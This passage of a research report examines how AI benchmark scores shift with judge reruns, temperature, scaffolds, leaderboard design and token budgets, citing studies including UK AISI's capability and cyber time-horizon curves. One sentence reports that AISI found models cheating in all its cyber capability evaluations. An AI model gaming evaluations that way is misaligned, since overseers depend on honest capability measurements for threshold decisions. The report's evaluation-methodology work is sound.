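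Three runs of the default setup gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, 21.2% of the verdicts changed between two runs. The total barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 verdicts that differed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

A fifth of the verdicts, then, would have changed with no change of instructions. To isolate the effect of a setting, Yorke subtracts this rerun disagreement. If D(a,b) is the share of verdicts that differ between a run of setup a and a run of setup b, then

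excess = D(a,b) − ½ [D(a,a) + D(b,b)]

The label-only setup differed from the default on 41.6% of verdicts. Rerunning the default changed 21.2% of verdicts and rerunning the label-only setup changed 5.6%, an average of 13.4%. The difference between the two setups was therefore 28.2 percentage points larger than the average difference between reruns.

The subtraction removes the disagreement that chance alone would produce. For one prompt, let p_k be the probability of outcome k (win, tie or loss) under setup a, and q_k the probability under setup b. Two independent runs of a disagree with probability 1 − Σp_k², two runs of b with probability 1 − Σq_k², and one run of each with probability 1 − Σp_k q_k. Putting these into the formula leaves ½ Σ(p_k − q_k)². This is zero whenever the two setups give the same probabilities, however noisy both are. If a prompt is a coin toss between a win and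 a loss under one setup and a certain win under the other, it adds 0.25. A difference in consistency alone therefore also produces an excess, which Yorke counts as part of the effect.

| Judge setup, compared with the default | Change in total score | Verdicts changed | Setup's own rerun disagreement | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
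| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

More than a quarter of the verdicts changed under the accuracy-first criteria, but the rerun baseline shows that about three-quarters of that is ordinary disagreement between reruns. The label-only setup had a much larger effect, mostly because the judge called more ties. Only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Yorke can't tell how much of the label-only effect comes from the missing reasoning, because that version also drops some of the other instructions.

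The 21.2% is probably near the high end of what testers should expect. Yorke chose two models that were almost equally good, so many comparisons were close, and close verdicts change most often. On a rerun, verdicts changed for 43.4% of tied prompts, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest winners. Yorke also cites Ayyagari, who reran four judges ten times each and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed. A test with an automatic check, such as whether an exploit works, avoids the judge's noise, though the model's own attempts will still vary.

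Scores vary more between reruns on small tests because random errors cancel less. If a rerun moves the score by about one percentage point on 500 prompts, the same instability on 25 prompts would typically move it by four or five, since this kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. A tester with a small set of hard tasks could easily mistake that change for the effect of a new setting. To avoid this, she can run each configuration at least twice and check whether scores differ more between configurations than between reruns of the same one. Variance-component models extend this comparison to a whole grid.

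### Temperature

Yorke's reruns show that identical prompts can give different answers even at temperature zero, at least when the model runs on a provider's servers. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable next one, so its answers should be identical.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces differences in output between identical requests to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on demand, can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost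 equally likely tokens ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different.

Thinking Machines asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

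This may also help explain why Yorke's label-only judges were so consistent. A judge that writes only one label has very few points where its output can vary, compared with hundreds when it writes out its reasoning.

An outside tester can't install that software on a provider's servers. Even if she could, repeatable answers wouldn't make the score more representative, because a trivial change to the prompt might still produce different answers.

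The evidence on whether higher temperatures change average results comes mostly from simulated surveys and is mixed. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon* (2025), rewording the questions generally brought the simulated answers closer to those of real people, while making the sampling more random made little difference. Cummins, however, cites earlier studies in which temperature changed the answers substantially. These findings don't establish whether temperature affects average results on capability tests, especially those that allow several attempts per task, where more varied attempts could help.

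## Scaffold grids: two controlled studies and the leaderboards

Rewording a prompt changes a model's input, while changing the scaffold can also change what the model is able to do. Scaffold grids tend to be small because someone has to build or adapt each scaffold.

### A preregistered grid

The 28-point difference between harnesses mentioned near the start comes from a grid that Starace preregistered and then published in June 2026. It used 53 Level 1 questions (the easiest level) and 86 Level 2 questions from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models had three attempts at each question under each of three scaffolds, for 6,255 planned runs. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three from Anthropic, which were, from weakest to strongest, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

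In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it submits an answer. In planner-actor-rater, the same model takes three roles. As planner it lists the next steps, as actor it carries them out with tools, and as rater it accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a detailed plan without tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and follows it.

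Starace registered four predictions:

- The choice of scaffold would change at least one model's Level 1 accuracy by ten points or more.
- The strongest models would be less sensitive to the scaffold than weaker ones.
- Planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1.
- Planner-then-executor would do best on questions that come with files to read.

The main statistic is the scaffold gap, which is a model's accuracy under its best scaffold minus its accuracy under its worst:

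G = max(a₁, a₂, a₃) − min(a₁, a₂, a₃)

A gap defined this way can't be negative, and chance alone will usually make it positive. GPT-5.5's gap at Level 1 was 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 11.9. Such an interval would nearly always exclude zero, even if the three scaffolds were equally good. Judging from the uncertainty in the differences between pairs of scaffolds, equally good scaffolds would typically produce a gap of about four points here. The pairwise differences are a better guide to whether the scaffold matters, and for GPT-5.5 none was statistically significant at either level.

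The prediction of a ten-point gap held, since Haiku's accuracy at Level 1 varied by 23 points. The table shows accuracy at Level 2, excluding runs that failed because of a software defect. The last column compares only the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap across all three | Gap between the planning scaffolds |
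|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Opus has the largest gap, although it is Anthropic's strongest model in the grid. With the same runs left out at Level 1, the gaps shrank as the models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 they didn't shrink. Starace also fitted two regressions, one in which each scaffold has the same effect on every model and one in which the effect can differ between models. The second fitted the data much better (p < 0.0001), and Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than most of the other models did. Starace therefore rejected the prediction that stronger models are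 less sensitive to the scaffold. The levels may differ because Opus had less room to improve at Level 1, where it already answered 83% of questions correctly under ReAct.

### Unequal tools and lost runs

Only ReAct departed from the planned tools. It had a web browser but no text editor, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. ReAct also averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with about 9 and 6 for the planning scaffolds, though some of that difference may come from operating a browser. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the tools and the working loop. Starace calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one.

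In that comparison, Opus's gap falls from 28 points to about 1 and Sonnet's from 22 to 3.5, while Haiku's stays at 26. Among Anthropic's models, the weakest is now the most sensitive, as Starace had predicted, though Gemini's 11-point gap means that strength can't be the whole explanation. The different tools might account for much of what Opus gained from the planning scaffolds, but it's impossible to tell from this grid because the tools and the loop changed together.

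The 28-point figure also depends on how failed runs are scored. Partway through the test, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's software library didn't recognise. The defect affected 314 runs, all by Anthropic models under the planning scaffolds. Of Opus's 258 runs under planner-actor-rater at Level 2, 180 succeeded and 43 hit the defect. Counting those 43 as wrong gives a score of 69.8%, 14 points above ReAct. Leaving them out gives 83.7%, 28 points above. If all 43 had succeeded, the difference would have been 31 points.

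Excluding the failed runs assumes they would have gone about as well as the others, which may be too generous. The error arose where the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the conversation. This happens in long runs, which probably involve harder questions.

The defect appeared halfway through the study, so no rule for handling it could have been preregistered. Starace reported the main results with failed runs counted as wrong, with them left out, and again for only the questions where every combination of model and scaffold had at least one completed attempt. These analyses form a small multiverse, and 28 points is the highest result among them.

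The models were also tested with reasoning switched off, though a skilled user would probably turn it on. The Anthropic account ran out of credit twice, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished without an error. Fifteen of the 30 cells were incomplete, all of them for Anthropic models. Starace also skipped a planned submission to GAIA's held-out test questions. The answers to the questions in the grid are public, so the models may have memorised some of them.

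The registration still helped, because it lets readers see that the predictions about stronger models and about files failed, and that planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 only for Anthropic's models. Publishing the whole grid helped more, because anyone who distrusts the comparison with ReAct can calculate the gap between the planning scaffolds from the published scores. A fixed protocol that specified ReAct would have reported 56% for Opus, and readers could not have learned that the same model scored above 80% in two other setups.

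### Safety answers in four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger grid, and the results seem at first to contradict this. Starace summarises an earlier version of the paper as finding that scaffolds have little effect on measured safety once the answer format is held constant, but the current version, dated October 2026, supports a narrower claim.

Six models answered 2,617 questions in four setups, producing 62,808 records, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded records were 2,000 answers that turned out to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the planned Gemini 3 Pro. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), and whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. All but the refusal questions were multiple choice.

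In the direct setup, the model received only the question. ReAct added a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the critic setup, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer, and the first could then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each one separately and combined the results.

The share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores up to two points apart as equivalent. ReAct and the critic passed that test, while map-reduce fell well outside the margin.

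Much of the loss under map-reduce seems to come from changing the question. The calls that answer the sub-questions, known as workers, don't see the original question, and the splitting step usually drops the answer options. Gringras traced 150 runs and found signs of answer options in half of the prompts for the splitting step, but in at most 4% of the prompts at any worker position. When a modified version passed the options to every worker, Opus 4.6 gave 186 safe answers to 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, compared with 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 189 when asked directly. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

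To study format separately, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 33.7% when multiple-choice to 53.3% when open-ended. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. Software marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect the marking as well as the format.

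The claim that scaffolds matter little within a format rests on the same experiment. It compared asking questions directly with a scaffold that gave the full question to three workers and merged their answers. Both setups got 772 of 1,100 answers right in multiple-choice form, while in open-ended form the direct setup got 843 and the scaffold got 837. But this scaffold never splits the question, so the result can't be extended to the version of map-reduce that lost 7.3 points in the main study.

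### A specification curve for the analysis

Gringras also used specification curves, but varied the analysis instead of the scaffold. The main curve covered 18 specifications, combining three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce made answers significantly less safe in all 18, with the odds of a safe answer between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds for direct questions. ReAct had a significant effect in 12 specifications and the critic in 15.

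An exploratory analysis varied nine choices across 384 specifications. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them and significantly reduced safety in 233 (91%). The results for the critic were less stable. It scored slightly below direct questions in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement.

The preregistered plan called for between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications and 500 shuffles. Gringras lists the smaller curves as a deviation and notes that counting significant results doesn't test the curve as a whole. The 18 specifications use largely the same answers, so their agreement on map-reduce is weaker evidence than agreement among 18 separate studies would be, much as in the hurricane example.

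The main curve also used a fixed scoring method, although the choice of method mattered a great deal. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords. Gringras later compared keyword search with a language model judge on five exploratory findings, and concluded that keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them.

### Why both studies can be right

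Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Gringras's headline figures average over models, while Starace's gap is the difference between a single model's best and worst setups. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Starace's gap, calculated on the same data, is 18 points for Opus 4.6 and 19 for Llama 4.

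Averaging also hides differences between models in the GAIA scores. Averaged across the five models, the two planning scaffolds differ by only about three points at Level 2, because Gemini's 11-point advantage with planner-then-executor partly offsets Haiku's 26-point advantage with planner-actor-rater. A regulator concerned with one model would learn little from either average.

Averaging over questions can hide just as much. The critic setup looked equivalent to direct questions overall, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose answer was in the passage. It raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on those where the correct response was that the passage didn't contain the answer. Both changes apparently occurred because the critic made the models more cautious.

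The tasks also differ in how much a scaffold can help. Many GAIA questions are impossible without tools, while the safety questions contain everything the model needs to answer them. Gringras's ReAct scaffold calls the model again only if the model uses a tool. That happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs that have a record of it. In the other three-quarters, the model answered in a single call, as it did in the direct setup, so a large effect would have been surprising.

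Tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking are closer to GAIA in this respect, because the model has to take many steps with tools. Gringras did not test such capabilities, so the finding that ReAct and a critic make little difference shouldn't be assumed to hold for them.

### Agreement between scaffolds on leaderboards

Public leaderboards contain unplanned scaffold grids with many missing cells. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project at Princeton University. The runs cover nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model.

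They estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models if both were used on the same tasks. Their measure is

ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n)

Here M is the variance in ability between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, T is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, S is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, E is the remaining variance, and n is the number of tasks. With very many tasks, the formula reduces to M / (M + S), so agreement is 0.8 if S is a quarter of M and 0.2 if S is four times M. A scaffold that helps every model equally has no effect on ρ, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

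Agreement was highest, at 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947), on CORE-Bench Hard, where models reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. It was lowest, at 0.151 (0.004 to 0.577), on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. These estimates are rough, mainly because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds.

A low value can have causes other than a badly made benchmark. If the models are nearly equal in ability, M is small, and modest differences in how well they suit a scaffold can reorder them. The leaderboard's scaffolds are also an unusual sample, because most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. The model rankings from such a pair may differ more than those from two general-purpose scaffolds would.

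Adding tasks does little to fix this. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale where 1 means an error-free ranking. With k scaffolds and unlimited tasks, that reliability can't rise above M / (M + S/k). If M and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, the ceiling is 0.67. On the real benchmarks, unlimited tasks would add less than 0.1 to reliability, and on Online-Mind2Web they would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. To rank the underlying models more reliably there, a tester would need more scaffolds.

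Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on how well the task suits the scaffold than on how well it suits the model. If a model solves half of the tasks under each of two scaffolds, but not the same half, it scores 50% both times, yet someone who tries both scaffolds can solve more than half of the tasks. A tester could report that larger share next to the separate scores, but would have to repeat the runs to rule out luck.

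### Neighbours on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The leaderboard gives an interval for each model's score, based only on how much results vary when the model repeats the same tasks. Among 17 models ranked by score, those intervals separate 4 of the 16 adjacent pairs.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed 22,198 trials of these models under six harnesses. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and the possibility that a model happens to suit the harness, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

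Messing estimates that differences in how well a model and harness match make scores vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models run under the same harness, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation, from this variation alone, of 3.5 × √2, or about five points. The models would have to be almost ten points apart for the 95% interval on that difference to exclude zero.

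Overlap between neighbours, the models with the closest scores, doesn't make the whole ranking meaningless, since a model near the top may still be clearly better than one near the bottom. Harnesses may not account for all of the overlap, because the wider intervals also include the uncertainty from having only 89 tasks.

### Does a score belong to the model or the system?

Whether variation between scaffolds counts as error depends on what the tester wants to estimate. Messing treats scaffolds like different wordings of a prompt. On this view, a model has an underlying ability that any single scaffold measures with some distortion, so testers should average over several scaffolds and report the remaining uncertainty. This makes sense for someone who wants to compare models or track their progress over the years without a particular product in mind.

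The alternative is to treat the scaffold as part of what the test measures. People always use a model through software, and a company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how well that assistant works. If the model suits its scaffold unusually well, the customer benefits, so there is no reason to average that advantage away across scaffolds. Gringras likewise recommends that safety tests evaluate the intended combination of model, prompt and scaffold.

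Hardy and colleagues found that the same data from nine benchmarks ranked combinations of model and scaffold much more reliably than models alone. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for the combinations and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models. A leaderboard can therefore be an excellent guide to which system to buy without reliably showing which company has the better model.

Both views have drawbacks. A system's score may no longer apply once the developer updates the scaffold, and it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in another. Averaging makes sense only for scaffolds that are equivalent in Del Giudice and Gangestad's sense. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the task, answer format and scoring the same, and map-reduce arguably violates that condition when it withholds the answer options from the workers. Even among equivalent scaffolds, the average depends on which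 ones people happen to have built.

A company that offers a model only inside its own product can reasonably test just that product when checking whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If outsiders can build their own scaffolds, the highest score matters more than the average. With the defective runs left out, Opus 4.7 answered 56% of GAIA's Level 2 questions correctly under ReAct, 74% on average across the three scaffolds and 84% under the best. If 80% were the threshold for some dangerous skill, only the best score would show that the model had crossed it.

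Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on its absolute score, which can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. A scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score doesn't change their order on a leaderboard, but it can move several models across a threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks.

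## Token budgets: the UK AI Security Institute's capability curves

Token budgets have a natural order, unlike prompts and scaffolds, so scores at different budgets form a curve instead of a set of separate scores. The curve shows whether scores had levelled off or were still rising when the test stopped.

Budgets are also cheaper to vary than other settings. A run that stops at 10 million tokens has already passed 1 million and 5 million on the way. If the tester logs the point at which the model solved the task, one set of runs gives the score at every smaller budget, assuming the model doesn't work differently when it knows its limit. The curve is

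S(t) = (runs that reached a correct answer within t tokens) / (all runs)

It can never fall, because a run that has succeeded by 1 million tokens still counts as a success at 10 million.

### Six models, five benchmarks

In June 2026, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues published the broadest set of these curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI. They tested each model on five benchmarks under two feedback conditions, using one simple ReAct-style scaffold throughout. They ran each of the 398 tasks five times per model and condition, for a total of 23,880 runs.

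The institute made three changes to the usual test conditions. It set budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the typical defaults. When a run's history grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary so it could keep working beyond its context window. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if a judge model found that three or more in a row meant the same thing.

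In one feedback condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), and the run ended after the first fully correct answer.

The table compares each benchmark's typical published budget with the study's cap. It uses the largest published budget where these vary. Gains are averages across the six models and both feedback conditions.

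| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Curve at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Flat for most models |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Rising for most newer models |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Rising for all six |
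| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Flat for all six |

McFadyen and colleagues added two sets of cybersecurity results that AISI had already collected on a partly different group of models. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

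On Terminal-Bench, raising the token budget from the largest typical one to the cap added only 1.3 points, but the cap was just 37% higher. That rate is equivalent to about nine points for every tenfold increase, and the curve was still rising. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% for the two software benchmarks, apparently because it measures from 1 million tokens. Both figures are fair, so a tester could choose between them to make budgets look important or unimportant. Publishing the curve makes that choice much less useful.

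The labels in the last column are rough. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the last doubling of the budget adds less than 0.3 points, which is equivalent to one point per tenfold increase in budget. Each FrontierMath curve for one feedback condition is based on 60 runs, so a single success during that doubling adds 1.7 points and makes the curve "rising". On the capture-the-flag tasks, two such successes out of 355 runs would be enough.

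The comparison between generations is more reliable. On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models tended to solve more tasks at the largest budget and to solve them more consistently across runs, though they didn't always use fewer tokens. A fixed budget can therefore understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's, making progress look slower than it is.

### Time horizons

AISI first reported large gains at high token budgets on its cyber tasks in March 2026. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six tasks. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

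AISI also expresses these scores as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets the probability at 80%. Its task lengths come from timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. AISI fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which success is 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

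AISI reported in July that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the estimated time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A trend that much steeper would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. Lyptus Research found a similar effect using a 50% success rate. Its estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

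A model's measured time horizon depends on the token budget because longer tasks use more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew with the time a person needs for the task, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the tasks that determine a long horizon. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

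The figure of 14 hours is much less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described the suite in May, the longest task took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon would be an extrapolation. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few people had been timed on them. AISI also wrote in May that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate horizons. The July estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical method that can keep an estimate finite when a model solves nearly every task, but the result then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The 60% figure is uncertain for the same reasons, since it comes from these horizons.

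### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 100 million tokens can give them all to one run or split them among ten. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of p = 10% per attempt and k = 10 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A model that usually fails can therefore be quite dangerous when used by someone who can keep trying.

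The formula requires the attempts to be independent and to have the same p. Attempts aren't independent if later ones use notes from earlier ones, if a defender blocks the attacker after the first try, or if one software fault ruins several runs, as happened in Starace's study. p also differs between tasks. Suppose a model always solves 10 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 90. Its average success rate is 10%, and it still solves only 10% of the tasks when given ten attempts at each. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, using the average rate in the formula overstates the share of tasks solved with repeated attempts.

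McFadyen and colleagues avoid this mistake by working task by task. If c of n runs succeeded, the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in ten runs and k = 5, this gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%. When k equals n, any task with one success counts as solved, so a single marking error can be enough. They checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge had wrongly accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten attempts would inflate the score by at most about half a point.

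They then compared one run that uses a benchmark's full token cap with ten runs that each get a tenth of it. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores above the median.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
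| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting a token budget across several runs helps most on the question-and-answer benchmarks, where attempts are short. On the other three benchmarks, starting a new run helps more than continuing the current one only after the current run has used millions of tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though 12 tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

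Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied the same trade-off on 14 open-ended problems that have no known best solution, such as packing shapes or speeding up code. They gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens per session and rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The scale allows an exact comparison with independent attempts. If one side keeps the best of n attempts and the other the best of m, the overall best is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). A lead of d Elo points means a winning probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Setting the two equal gives

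d = 400 log₁₀(n/m)

so ten times as many attempts are worth 400 points.

Several agents beat that rate early in a session, but by the largest budgets all four had fallen below it. On one shape-packing problem, the model Kimi K2.7 fell below it at 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted that a budget of 100 million would be best split among three sessions. (Their formula rounds 100/38 down, which would give two, but they report the prediction as three.)

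Liu and colleagues tried six splits, and three sessions worked best. Three sessions beat a single session by 264 Elo points, or about 82% of comparisons won, and ten short sessions by 355 points, or about 89%. They suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and becomes less and less likely to abandon it, so starting fresh eventually helps more than refining the old approach. Their evidence on splitting comes from one packing problem and a machine-learning benchmark, but it suggests that testing only the extremes could miss the best split.

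Extra attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. A hacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but someone with an open research question often can't tell whether an answer is right, so the score with feedback would overstate how much the model could help them.

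### What an unfinished curve can show

A run that reaches its token limit without an answer is unfinished, and counting it as a failure assumes that more tokens wouldn't have helped. If the curve is still rising at the limit, some of those runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens. The score at the limit is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do in that setup.

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget. This model would be below a 40% capability threshold at every budget tested, but it would cross the threshold at about 180 million tokens if the trend continued. The trend might also stop at 60 million. The results don't show which would happen, so a regulator who treats 30% as the model's limit is making an assumption that the test doesn't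 support.

Records of how the runs ended can narrow the range. On Terminal-Bench with feedback, 65.8% of runs succeeded, 21.0% stopped because the model kept repeating an answer, and 13.2% ran out of tokens. A larger budget alone could therefore have raised the score to at most 79.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs ran out of tokens, so a larger budget alone could have added at most 0.3 percentage points. These limits assume the same stopping rule. A scaffold that prompted the model to try a new approach when it repeated itself might raise the scores further.

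The lower bound also holds only if the successes are genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a longer run gives a model more time to find a loophole. A score from a few dozen runs can also be too high by chance.

### The case for a cap

AISI still caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones and calculate time horizons, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Small budgets also save money. A run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, which adds up over many tasks and repeats.

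The cap may be good enough for comparing models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used it to match open-weight models with earlier closed models of similar ability. The matches stayed the same at 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks. However, the price of a given token budget depends on the model. A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

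Comparability is a good reason to report the score at 2.5 million tokens, but it hardly justifies stopping there, because a longer run also provides that score. The argument about measurable horizons is even weaker, because if models solve nearly everything without a cap, the suite needs harder tasks, and a tight budget only hides that need. The serious objection to longer runs is their cost, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether less compute-intensive versions of a test count as good practice.

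AISI wants evaluators to report curves, especially when performance may still be rising. McFadyen and colleagues add that testers should state the rules on feedback and resubmission, and compare generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Of 61 sources they reviewed, 42 gave no token budget. By contrast, a US government assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, published by the standards agency NIST, states the 100-million-token limit alongside the result, an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones.

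AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still expands the range of tasks a model can solve. A model tested below that budget may score low only because the test ended too soon, so a low score above it is better evidence that the model is weak, at least in that scaffold.

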